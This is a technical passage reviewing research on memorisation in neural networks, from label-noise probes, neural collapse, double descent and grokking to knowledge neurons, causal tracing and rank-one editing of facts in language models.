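When the later layers tangle the true classes again, they may erase the information about those classes or only make it harder to use. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested which happens with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations of one layer. For each class, the probe takes the training images with that label, including those labelled at random, and finds the directions that account for 99% of the variation in their activations. It then assigns a new image to the class whose directions lie at the smallest angle to the image's activation vector.

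In almost every network trained with partly random labels, the probe classified new images more accurately than the network itself for at least one layer. The most striking cases had a corruption degree of 80%, where four images in five received a random label. An MLP trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) classified 34% of the test images correctly, while the probe exceeded 80% in the later layers. A convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing classified 25% correctly, compared with about 75% for the probe.

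A probe built from mostly wrong labels can find the right classes because the true class is still the largest group under every label. With ten equally common classes, about 28% of the images labelled "3" show a 3, and each other digit makes up only 8%. A method that looks for the main directions of a point cloud can therefore pick out the true class. A network trained to fit every label has to separate that 28% from the other images labelled "3" and then give all of them the same answer.

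Ketha and Ramaswamy also built the probe from the true labels, to see how much information someone who knew those labels could recover from the network. For the MLP trained on MNIST with entirely random labels, the probe classified 95% of new digits correctly from the last hidden layer. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, it classified only 4% correctly, where chance is 1%. Stephenson and colleagues used CIFAR-100, which is harder than MNIST.

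Some of this information is present before training. A later paper, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026), applied the probe to networks with random initial weights, and it already performed well above chance. In the early layers of ResNet-18, with many random labels, it did better before training than the trained network did at its best epoch. A layer with thousands of random units passes on much of its input, and a probe can use this even if the network has learned nothing.

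The original probe compares sums of squares, so it is not linear and might have found information that no linear classifier could use. In the second paper, Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore also built a linear version with a single direction per class. It often did better than the original, though not in the early layers of ResNet-18. They then replaced the weights of the network's output layer with these directions and set the biases to zero. This improved accuracy on new images in most of the networks, with no further training. ResNet-18 was again the main exception, and the replacement lowered its accuracy when few of the labels were random.

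These results qualify the 2021 account without contradicting it. Manifold capacity concerns random labellings of the clouds, so it can fall a long way while a well-chosen direction for each class still works. "Tangled again" is thus a fair description of the geometry, but it should not be taken to mean that the late layers have lost the true classes. (The 2025 paper's summary of earlier work has the rewinding result backwards, with the early layers as the ones to rewind. Its own experiments do not depend on this.)

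### Neural collapse and dilation

In a separate line of research, Papyan, Han and Donoho described the same shrinking of clouds in 2020 and named it neural collapse. If training continues long after a classifier has fitted its data, the last-layer activations of each class contract towards a single point. The class centres, measured from their common mean, move to equal lengths, with the angles between them equal and as wide as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centres is −1/(C − 1), so the centres point in opposite directions when there are two classes and are almost at right angles when there are a hundred. The output weights line up with the centres, and the classifier comes to choose the class whose centre is nearest.

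The usual measure of the contraction, NC1, compares the spread within classes with the spread between them:

NC1 = trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C

Σ_W is the covariance of the activations around their own class centres, Σ_B is the covariance of the centres around the overall mean, and ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, a generalised inverse that exists even for matrices without full rank. NC1 is zero when every class collapses to a point. Like manifold radius, it measures relative size, but it weights every point in a cloud equally.

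Collapse on the training data is weak evidence of generalisation. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) reports experiments with completely random labels on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 and a four-layer MLP. The networks memorised the labels by pushing the classes as far apart as possible, just as they do with correct labels. This agrees with the results of Stephenson and colleagues, where the clouds of examples grouped by permuted label also contracted.

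Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, measure NC1 on test images instead and call it dilation. They define memorisation as the sum, over training images with corrupted labels, of the distance between each image's activation vector and the centre of the test images' activation vectors for its true class. A network that does not fit the wrong labels keeps these images near the centres of their true classes, so it scores low.

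Their networks were MLPs with nine hidden layers of 2,048 units, each trained to tell two classes apart with between 2.5% and 40% of the labels corrupted. They took the classes from four image datasets and repeated each run ten times. As memorisation increased, the test clusters spread out, and the square root of NC1 grew roughly in proportion to memorisation as long as memorisation was not too large. Pulling the mislabelled images away from their true class therefore also spread out the test images of that class.

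The relation held with the same slope for two training losses, cross-entropy and label smoothing. Cross-entropy trains the network to put all its probability on the given label, while label smoothing trains it to spread a small part, here 10%, evenly over all classes. With smoothing, the networks memorised less for the same amount of noise, and their test accuracy was nearly always better. Two other losses, mean squared error and label relaxation, followed different curves, so the slope depends on the loss.

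Nguyen and colleagues turned this into a small mathematical model. Let h₁ and h₂ be the centres of the two classes, u₁ the position of the mislabelled images that truly belong to class 2, η the noise level, and r the spread of the correctly labelled images. The model requires

η‖h₂ − u₁‖ ≤ C_MD · r / ‖h₁ − h₂‖

and the same with the classes exchanged. The constant C_MD is the slope of the relation. To fit the wrong labels, the network has to move u₁ away from h₂ and towards h₁, and the inequality allows this only if r grows. The best solution is a compromise between the two. Nguyen and colleagues proved that, at low noise and under some conditions on the shape of the clusters, the spread relative to the distance between the centres is smaller with label smoothing than with cross-entropy.

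The theorem assumes the linear relation found in the experiments, so it explains why the losses differ but not why memorisation spreads out the test clusters. It covers only two classes and ignores any memorisation of correctly labelled images. The measurements come from the last hidden layer, so they do not show where in the network memorisation begins. But the networks are MLPs trained on real images, which Stephenson and colleagues did not test, and the main geometric effect appears in them too.

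*On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) provides some evidence about depth in MLPs and convolutional networks. It measures a network's effective depth, the depth at which choosing the nearest class centre becomes enough to classify the training examples. This depth tended to increase with the share of corrupted labels, which is consistent with random labels needing more layers of processing than real ones, but does not show an abrupt change at the end of the network.

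### When low dimension is a bad sign

In all this work, small, low-dimensional clouds are good for the task that the labels define, but they may be bad for other tasks. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) asked in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* whether the geometry of a network's training classes predicts how useful its features will be for classes it was not trained on.

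Chou and colleagues trained several kinds of image network on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, weight decay, optimiser and random seed. All the networks exceeded 99% accuracy on the training images and reached between 88% and 95% on the test images. They then froze each network and trained only a new linear classifier on its last hidden layer to recognise the CIFAR-100 classes. Networks with nearly equal accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed widely on this second task, and those with a higher manifold dimension tended to do better. In their poster, the correlation between dimension and transfer accuracy for five architectures ranges from 0.68 for EfficientNet-B0 to 0.95 for DenseNet-121.

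A second quantity, called utility, predicted transfer as well. It enters the capacity formula as a correction factor Ψ between 0 and 1:

α = Ψ(1 + 1/R²)/D

Without Ψ, this is the simple formula that gives impossibly high capacities for very small clouds. Utility falls towards zero as a cloud shrinks to a point, because shrinking it further then barely improves separability. Low utility therefore means the network has compressed its classes more than the task required. Chou and colleagues interpret low dimension and low utility together as overspecialisation, where a network relies on a few features that happen to suffice for its training classes. A standard example is a network that recognises cows by the grass behind them.

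They tested the two measures on 20 architectures from the PyTorch library, each with an older set of weights and a newer one that is always more accurate on ImageNet. Dimension and utility gave a clear prediction of which set would do better on a new dataset in 126 comparisons, and 92 of those predictions (73%) were correct. Choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, which matches a count over all 180 comparisons (20 architectures on nine datasets).

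The predictions were less accurate for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, than for convolutional networks. Among the architectures with a clear verdict, they were right in 80 of 99 comparisons for the convolutional networks and 12 of 27 for the three vision transformers. For the largest transformer, they were right in only one of nine. Three models are too few to conclude that the measures fail for transformers, but the success rate on convolutional networks cannot be assumed to carry over.

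High manifold dimension does not always mean good features either. Networks with random initial weights have very high manifold dimension and generalise poorly, so it makes sense to compare dimension only between trained networks of similar accuracy. When the new data were blurred or noisy versions of the original images, with the same classes as before, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance on them. None of these experiments used random labels, so they concern networks that have learned their own classes too narrowly, which is a different failure from memorising individual images. Low manifold dimension can occur with either failure, and also with successful learning.

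## Why memorisation comes later in training, and what model size changes

In the image experiments, the networks learned general features first and fitted the random labels later. Stephenson and colleagues explain this order using the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, so an example affects the network only through its contribution to the gradient. At the start of training, the contributions of randomly labelled examples nearly cancel each other out.

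### The gradient argument

A classifier computes a score N_c(x) for each class c, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P_M(c|x) = exp(N_c(x)) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σₖ exp(Nₖ(x))

Let P_L(c|x) be 1 for the training label of image x and 0 for every other class. The cross-entropy loss is the average of −log P_M for the training label. The logarithm turns the division into a subtraction, so the loss splits in two:

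L = −⟨Σ_c P_L(c|x) N_c(x)⟩ + ⟨log Z(x)⟩

The angle brackets denote an average over the training set. Only the first term contains the labels. Training on it raises the score of each image's label, while training on the second term lowers all the scores.

The next step is to see which examples add up. In the output layer, each score is a weighted sum of the activations φ_β of the last hidden layer. For the weight from unit β to class α, the two parts of the gradient are

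label-dependent: −⟨P_L(α|x) (φ_β(x) − φ̄_β)⟩

label-independent: +⟨P_M(α|x) (φ_β(x) − φ̄_β)⟩

where φ̄_β is the unit's average activation over the whole training set. (This form assumes that the classes are equally common, both in the labels and in the network's average predictions.) The label-dependent part counts only images labelled α, and adds up how far each one moves the unit from its average. Suppose the unit responds to whiskers. If the images labelled "cat" show cats, most of them push the unit above its average, and together they strengthen its connection to "cat". If they show a random mixture of things, some push it up and others down, and the sum stays small. The same holds in earlier layers, except that each activation is also multiplied by the sensitivity of the scores to the unit it feeds into.

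Now consider a network with small random initial weights. It gives every class about the same probability for every image, so P_M is nearly constant and the label-independent part becomes the average deviation from an average, which is zero. A network with small weights is also approximately linear in its input, so the label-dependent part depends on how the labels correlate with the input values x_γ. If a fraction ε of the labels is random, this correlation is, up to a constant factor,

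(1 − ε) × (average of x_γ over the correctly labelled images of the class) + a noise term of order √(εP/|D|)

for P classes and |D| training images, with inputs centred on zero.

CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. With half the labels random, the noise term is √(0.5 × 100/50,000), or about 0.03. This is because each label goes to about 250 randomly chosen images. If x_γ has a standard deviation of 1, its average over 250 independent images is typically about 0.06 away from zero, and the factor of one half reduces this to 0.03. If the true members of a class differ from the overall average by 0.2 on this input, they contribute 0.1, about three times as much as the noise. This advantage depends on the amount of data, since with 5,000 images the noise term would also be about 0.1.

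Early in training, the networks assigned many relabelled images to their true classes because the gradient at that stage comes mostly from correctly labelled images and strengthens features that the relabelled images also have.

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent on the whole dataset, but the experiments used batches of 1,024 images and Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient. In one batch the noise term is about 0.22, so the cancellation has to build up over many small steps.

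### The measured gradients

Stephenson and colleagues ruled out vanishing gradients, a simpler explanation for the lack of memorisation in early layers. The gradient can shrink as it passes backwards through a deep network, which makes the early layers learn slowly. They measured the gradient's size in every layer throughout training. In VGG-16, the gradients of the early layers did not vanish, and they became small only well after the network had memorised the random labels. AlexNet and ResNet-18 showed no vanishing gradients either, and in the Tiny ImageNet network the first layer had by far the largest gradient.

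The measurements also support the main prediction. Early in training, the label-dependent gradient from correctly labelled images was much larger than that from relabelled ones. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, this was true of every layer until about epoch 150. The label-independent gradients from the two sets were roughly equal. Some layers near the output were exceptions. Relabelled images produced a large label-dependent gradient from early on in AlexNet's last two layers, and a noticeable one in the later layers of the Tiny ImageNet network.

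ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 is evidence that these exceptions do not explain why memorisation concentrates in late layers. There the correct labels dominated in all layers at first, yet the network still ended up memorising in its last two. The cancellation argument applies equally to every layer, so it explains why memorisation comes later in training but not why it happens in late layers. Stephenson and colleagues list the abrupt change with depth as an open problem. The cancellation argument also holds only near the initial weights, so it cannot predict when memorisation will begin.

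*When and how epochwise double descent happens* (Stephenson and Lee, 2021), a follow-up by the same first author, explains the timing more fully using linear models, in which gradient descent learns each direction of variation in the data at its own rate. If the data have variance λ along a direction and the learning rate is γ, each step multiplies the remaining error there by 1 − γλ. Learning that direction takes roughly 1/(γλ) steps, so a direction with a hundred times the variance takes about a hundredth as many steps. Features that many examples share tend to produce more variance than the peculiarities of single examples.

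Memorisation also comes late in diffusion models, which generate images or other data by gradually removing noise. In experiments on artificial data, *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) found that the time a model took to generalise did not depend on the number of training examples n, while the time before it began to memorise was proportional to n/W, where W is the width of the network. Doubling the width therefore halves the time before memorisation, and doubling the data doubles it, which lengthens the period in which training can safely stop.

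Stephenson and colleagues had expected width to have the opposite effect in classifiers. Very wide networks tend to stay near their initial weights, where the cancellation holds, so they might rely more on shared features. But a network whose weights barely move also learns few new features. In their 2025 paper, Chou and colleagues trained two-layer networks on Gaussian clouds, with settings ranging from this "lazy" training to "rich" training, in which the features change substantially. The richer the training, the more the manifold capacity increased. Staying near the initial weights may therefore keep a network from memorising random labels while also limiting how well it separates the true classes.

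### Double descent and manifold dimension

Classical statistics predicts that test error first falls as a model gets larger and then rises, because a large model fits the noise in its training data. In many neural networks, the error falls again if the model keeps growing, a pattern called double descent. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated it in convolutional networks, ResNets and transformers.

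The peak in test error lies near the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit all its training examples. Nakkiran and colleagues define a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. The peak occurs where this number matches the size of the training set. They suggest that, at the threshold, essentially only one setting of the model fits the data, and forcing it to fit a few wrong labels ruins its predictions elsewhere. A larger model can fit the data in many ways, including some that fit the wrong labels with little effect on other predictions. Label noise makes the peak higher, but transformers trained to translate had a peak even without added noise. For some model sizes, training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave worse results than training on 4,000, because the larger set moved the threshold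 towards larger models.

Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, derived the effect exactly for linear regression and for a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. At the threshold, the variance diverges, so predictions depend heavily on which examples are in the training set. This happens because the training data barely cover some directions in feature space. They also showed that a model too simple for the true rule can overfit even without label noise, because the part of the signal it cannot represent acts like noise.

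Stephenson and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-100 with 10% label noise, and measured the class manifolds of test images. At the end of training, manifold dimension fell, rose and fell again as width increased, following the double descent in test error. Radius and centre correlation changed steadily with width, much as they did at the best epoch. A higher dimension lowers manifold capacity, so the rise in dimension is consistent with the drop in accuracy.

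They suggest, but did not test, that width has two opposing effects. A wider layer has more directions into which a cloud can spread, but it also has more room between clouds, so a separating boundary may meet fewer of those directions. The evidence is also weaker than that from the rewinding experiments, because it shows only that dimension and test error move together across versions of one network on one dataset. If the features of new images become disordered near the threshold, both would rise, and the higher dimension might be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

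A different measure gives a similar result for where label noise has its effect. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) take each image's nearest neighbour in one representation and find its rank among the image's neighbours in another. The average rank, rescaled, is 0 if the two representations agree on nearest neighbours and about 1 if they are unrelated. They compare networks trained on the same data from different initial weights, using one-hidden-layer MLPs on handwritten digits and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

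As width increased, the disagreement between hidden layers followed a double descent, and in the widest networks it approached zero at every noise level. The final class scores came to agree only when there was no label noise. In wide networks, then, moderate noise mainly affected the last step, from hidden layer to scores. This is consistent with late memorisation. However, in very wide networks, hidden layers trained on correct labels became nearly equivalent to layers with random weights, so there may simply have been little for moderate noise to damage. Training on entirely random labels did alter the hidden layer, leaving it with less information than random weights would provide.

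Double descent can also occur during training, with test error falling, rising as the network fits the wrong labels, and then falling again. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to longer training, which increases the model's effective complexity until it passes the threshold. Stephenson and Lee propose instead that some informative features in the data are slow to learn. In their linear model, label noise affects only the faster directions, so the slow ones improve the predictions once the model learns them.

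They tested the predictions of this model on ResNet-18 networks of several widths, with up to 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels random. The second fall in error appeared only in wider networks and only above about 2.5% label noise. At higher noise levels, it no longer brought the error below its first minimum. Removing slow features from the images eliminated the effect but reduced accuracy. Changing the training dynamics also eliminated it, without reducing accuracy. This second result is evidence against the complexity explanation, under which longer training should always get a large enough network past the peak in error. It also means that a network can still be learning general features after it has begun to memorise.

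### Directions for data points and for features

None of these measurements shows what a network stores when it memorises an example. A small artificial model from Anthropic gives one possible answer, based on superposition.

In this line of work, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space. A space of n dimensions can hold only n perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. This causes interference, since activating one feature slightly activates others. If each feature is rarely present, few are active together and a ReLU can filter out most of the interference. For example, a network with two dimensions can represent five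 sparse features as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

Those networks had unlimited training data. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same kind of model on finite datasets:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The model compresses an input x into a short vector h and is trained to reconstruct x from h. The inputs had 10,000 features, each absent with probability 0.999, so examples contained ten features on average. In the main experiments h had only two dimensions, which made it possible to plot everything the model stored.

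With a small dataset, the directions for individual features formed no recognisable pattern, but the model gave each training example its own direction, and together the examples formed the corners of a regular polygon. With a large dataset, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon and the model largely ignored the rest. Between the two regimes, the arrangement was disordered, and the loss on new data rose before it fell. This is double descent as a function of dataset size. It occurred without any wrong labels, because two dimensions cannot represent 10,000 features without error.

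Henighan and colleagues measured the change with a quantity they call dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ·hⱼ)²

Here ĥᵢ is hᵢ scaled to length 1. An example with a direction to itself scores 1, and each of T examples in a regular polygon scores 2/T. The score is an example's share of the available dimensions, which is different from manifold dimension.

Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, replicated the three regimes, although his models switched to storing features at 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original runs. Changing how often features occurred moved this switch, but changing the weight decay, which penalises large weights, did not. Models began to store features once the dataset contained each one about ten times, though the pattern was less exact with more than two hidden dimensions. The result resembles the gradient argument, in that a feature has to recur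 across examples before the model learns it in preference to the examples themselves.

In another of Jermyn's experiments, one example appeared five times in a dataset of 30,000. The model learned four general features and stored the repeated example in place of the fifth. Repeating an example two or three times did not have this effect. A model can therefore memorise a repeated example while learning general features from the rest of the data.

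Henighan and colleagues wanted to understand how a language model might memorise text. Superposition could store many memorised passages in few dimensions, because a model processes one passage at a time and the passages would rarely interfere with one another. Reserving one hidden unit for each passage would be very wasteful by comparison. Their toy model does not show that language models use superposition this way in practice. It has no classes, no attention and no labels to predict, and they expect the theory to be too simple.

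### Grokking as a race

In some tasks, memorisation comes before generalisation instead of after it. Small transformers that learn modular arithmetic can fit all their training examples long before they suddenly start getting new ones right. This is called grokking.

The gradient argument helps explain the reversal. In division modulo a prime p, the model is given two numbers a and b and must output the c for which c × b leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. If a is not zero, every non-zero answer occurs exactly once as b varies, so neither number alone carries information about the answer. Near the initial weights, the correct labels are therefore almost as uncorrelated with the inputs as random labels, and the general rule loses most of its early advantage.

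In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) treat memorising and generalising as a race and measure the speed of each separately. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on modular division for the ten primes from 97 to 139, with ten random seeds for each width and prime. The training data was half of all pairs (a, b), and the generalisation time is the number of epochs until accuracy on the other half reaches 99%. To measure memorisation time, they trained the same model on random sequences with random labels, matched to the arithmetic task in number of examples and information content, until training accuracy reached 99%.

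As model size increased, three regimes appeared:

- The smallest models learned neither the training examples nor the rule.
- Medium-sized models generalised without delay.
- Larger models memorised first and generalised later.

Some models generalised immediately instead of grokking, even though their estimated capacity was more than enough to memorise the training data, because the rule was quicker to learn. For p = 113, the training set has 6,328 examples, and storing their labels as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits. By Song and Ye's estimate of 0.785 bits per parameter, this requires roughly 55,000 parameters.

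Larger models needed less time for both, but memorisation sped up more steeply at first. Its time depended mainly on f, the fraction of the model's capacity that the random labels would fill:

memorisation time ≈ 12.07 × exp(11.1f) epochs

This gives about 37 epochs when the data would fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 when the data would fill half. Doubling the number of parameters roughly halved the time to generalise. At some model size, memorisation and generalisation take equally long, and larger models memorise first.

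The crossing point predicted the model size at which grokking began, and did so better than the size needed to store the labels. Across the ten primes, the rank correlation between the predicted and observed sizes was 0.988, although grokking typically began at a size 32% below the prediction. A larger prime means more training data, which slows memorisation, and the fitted curves no longer cross above a prime of about 168. Song and Ye found model sizes that consistently grokked at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199, so the limit is approximate.

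The gap between prediction and observation changed with the training settings, so the method needs recalibrating for each new set-up. The generalisation time may also include some memorisation, since both can happen in the same run. A random-label dataset with the same information content may be harder or easier to fit for other reasons. The results are for whole transformers and do not show how much of the memorisation took place in their MLP layers.

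Even so, the experiments show that whether memorisation comes first depends on the task, the amount of data and the size of the model. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that much of the verbatim memorisation in the Pythia language models arose while the models were learning basic grammar, or even earlier. Their results also contradict earlier evidence that larger language models memorise faster.

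## Feed-forward layers as stores of facts, 2020 to 2024

The geometric experiments measured how activations change as a network memorises. From 2020, other researchers looked for memorised items in the weights of language models, especially in the MLP layers. They studied facts rather than random labels, in models that are small by current standards, such as BERT, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the largest of these at six billion parameters.

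### Keys, values and text patterns

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, asked what the weights of MLP layers do. They started from an older design called a key-value memory, which compares an input x with a list of keys kᵢ and returns a mixture of the corresponding values vᵢ:

memory(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ(x) vᵢ, with pᵢ(x) proportional to exp(kᵢ·x)

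An MLP layer, written as a sum over its hidden units, has nearly the same form as a key-value memory, with each unit's input weights as the key and its output weights as the value. The only difference is that the memory's coefficients always sum to 1. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the designers of the transformer had already pointed out the resemblance. Geva and colleagues also examined what the keys of a trained model respond to.

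"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" (Geva et al., 2021) studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 hidden units in each feed-forward layer. The researchers picked ten units at random from each layer, 160 in all, and retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that activated each unit most. A graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25, and classed each pattern as shallow (such as a shared last word) or semantic (such as a shared topic).

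The annotators found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and these patterns covered 65% to 80% of the sentence beginnings. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones became more common above that. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. Only one person annotated each key, and someone looking for patterns in 25 texts may find a few by chance. But a test without annotators supported the difference between layers, because removing the last word of a text changed the activation of units in the lower layers more than in the upper ones.

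To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next words. They then checked whether the top-scoring word was the actual next word in the text that activated the unit most. In layers 1 to 10, it almost never was. From layer 11, the share of units where the two words matched rose to about 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

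A single unit also rarely determines what its layer contributes. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of a layer's units, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-scoring word differed from every unit's top-scoring word. Many of the exceptions involved very common words such as "the", or inputs of fewer than five tokens. The study showed that hidden units respond to recognisable patterns in text, but it did not show that individual units store facts.

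### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made the stronger claim that a handful of hidden units, which they called knowledge neurons, express a given fact. They worked with BERT, a model that fills in blanks, and used prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Each hidden unit received a score for its contribution to the right answer:

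score = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

In this formula, w̄ is the unit's normal activation, P(w) is the probability of the right answer when the researchers set the activation to w, and P′ is the slope of P. If all other units stay fixed, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in probability from setting the unit's activation to zero.

Because some high-scoring units might respond to the wording of a prompt instead of the fact, Dai and colleagues used about nine wordings for each relation and kept the units that scored highly on most of them. Over 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.13 units per fact, out of the model's 36,864. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 units on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none. Setting the activations of a fact's units to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling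 them raised it by 31%.

Dai and colleagues adjusted a threshold until the average number of units for a relation lay between two and five, so the small number is partly due to their method. They also selected the units by a rule close to the test of setting them to zero, which made an effect in that test more likely. Sentences they collected from the web give better evidence. The units had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer (with the answer hidden), and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the subject.

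Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, raised a more basic objection by applying the same procedure to grammar. In BERT, it identified one unit for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Both were as localised as the units for facts and lay in the same upper layers. Suppressing the plural unit made plural words such as "several" less likely, but also "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun but more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues concluded that such units reflect how often words occur together.

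They also found that the edits seldom changed the model's answer. Suppressing the grammar units reversed the choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases. In earlier tests on facts by Yao and colleagues, editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The units clearly influence the answer, but a 29% drop in probability can easily leave the right answer the most probable, and much of its probability must come from the rest of the network.

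### Causal tracing

In 2022 the search moved to GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers that predicts the next word. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the researchers record every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
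2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which lowers that probability.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one recorded activation, at one position and layer. The probability that returns is the effect of that activation.

Across 1,000 facts that the model had completed correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points. Restoring a single MLP output recovered almost nothing, so Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers together. At the subject's last token, this recovered up to 6.6 points for MLP layers and up to 1.6 for attention layers. At the end of the prompt, restoring attention outputs had the larger effect.

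*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) proposed that the middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject once the model has read its full name, and that attention later copies them to the position where the model answers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) repeated the paper's causal tracing on a two-layer transformer, and there too the first MLP layer had a larger effect than the second.

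Individual cases vary a good deal around these averages. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the activation at "Mitsubishi" mattered, but not the one at "Electric". Niu and colleagues traced grammatical agreement and found no clear division between early MLP layers and late attention. They noted that many individual facts also lack this division.

The emphasis on middle layers also conflicts with Dai and colleagues, who found most of their units near the top of BERT. This may be partly because they measured units at the blank, where the answer appears, whereas the strongest MLP effects in GPT-2 XL were at the subject. Dankers and Titov describe a 2023 study by Haviv and colleagues that could fit both results. It found that the early layers of BERT and GPT-2 retrieved facts and idioms, and the deeper layers then increased the model's confidence in them.

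### Editing a fact with a rank-one update

Causal tracing tests activations, so Meng and colleagues also tried to change a fact by editing weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the vector of all hidden activations, k = σ(W₁x), and the value is the layer's output, v = W₂k. In the 2020 account, by contrast, each hidden unit has its own key.

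Write W for W₂, and suppose it stores pairs of keys and values, arranged as the columns of two matrices K and V. If W fits these pairs as well as possible, it minimises ‖WK − V‖², and setting the derivative to zero gives

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The edit looks for a new matrix Ŵ that still fits the old pairs as closely as possible but returns exactly v\* for one new key k\*:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

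Adding the constraint with a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers changes the condition to

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first condition from this one removes V. With C = KKᵀ, the result is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

and the requirement Ŵk\* = v\* then fixes Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The change has rank one because it is the product of a column and a row. The column Λ points from the old output to the new one. The row C⁻¹k\* keeps the change small along directions in which the stored keys have large components. V no longer appears in the formula, so the change can be computed without knowing what the layer already stores. Meng and colleagues estimated C from the hidden activations on a sample of Wikipedia text.

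A small case shows how this works. Take a layer with two hidden units and two outputs, the first of which favours "Paris" and the second "Rome". Its stored keys are (1, 0), which occurs four times in the sample and gives the output (1, 0), and (0, 1), which occurs once and gives (0, 0). With semicolons between rows,

W = [1, 0; 0, 0] and C = [4, 0; 0, 1]

Let the key for France be k\* = (1, 1). The layer's output for it is (1, 0), or "Paris". To change this to "Rome", set v\* = (0, 1), so that v\* − Wk\* = (−1, 1). Then C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), the denominator is 1.25, Λ = (−0.8, 0.8), and

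Ŵ = [0.8, −0.8; 0.2, 0.8]

The output for France is now exactly (0, 1). The output for the common key shifts from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.2), while the output for the rare key shifts more, from (0, 0) to (−0.8, 0.8). The total squared error over the five stored examples is 1.6. An edit that changed both columns equally, without using C, would have an error of 2.5.

In a real model, the researchers also have to find the key k\* and the value v\*. They compute k\* by averaging the hidden activations at the subject's last token over texts in which short random phrases precede the subject. They find v\* by searching for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer while keeping its predictions after "[subject] is a" close to the originals. The search accepts any vector that works, so a successful edit shows that an MLP layer can hold a fact in this form, but not that training stored the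 original fact that way.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements. The table gives results for 7,500 of them on GPT-2 XL. The first two columns of figures show how often the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows how often the true answer still had the higher probability for similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed.

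| Method | Original prompt | Reworded prompt | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Rank-one edit | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

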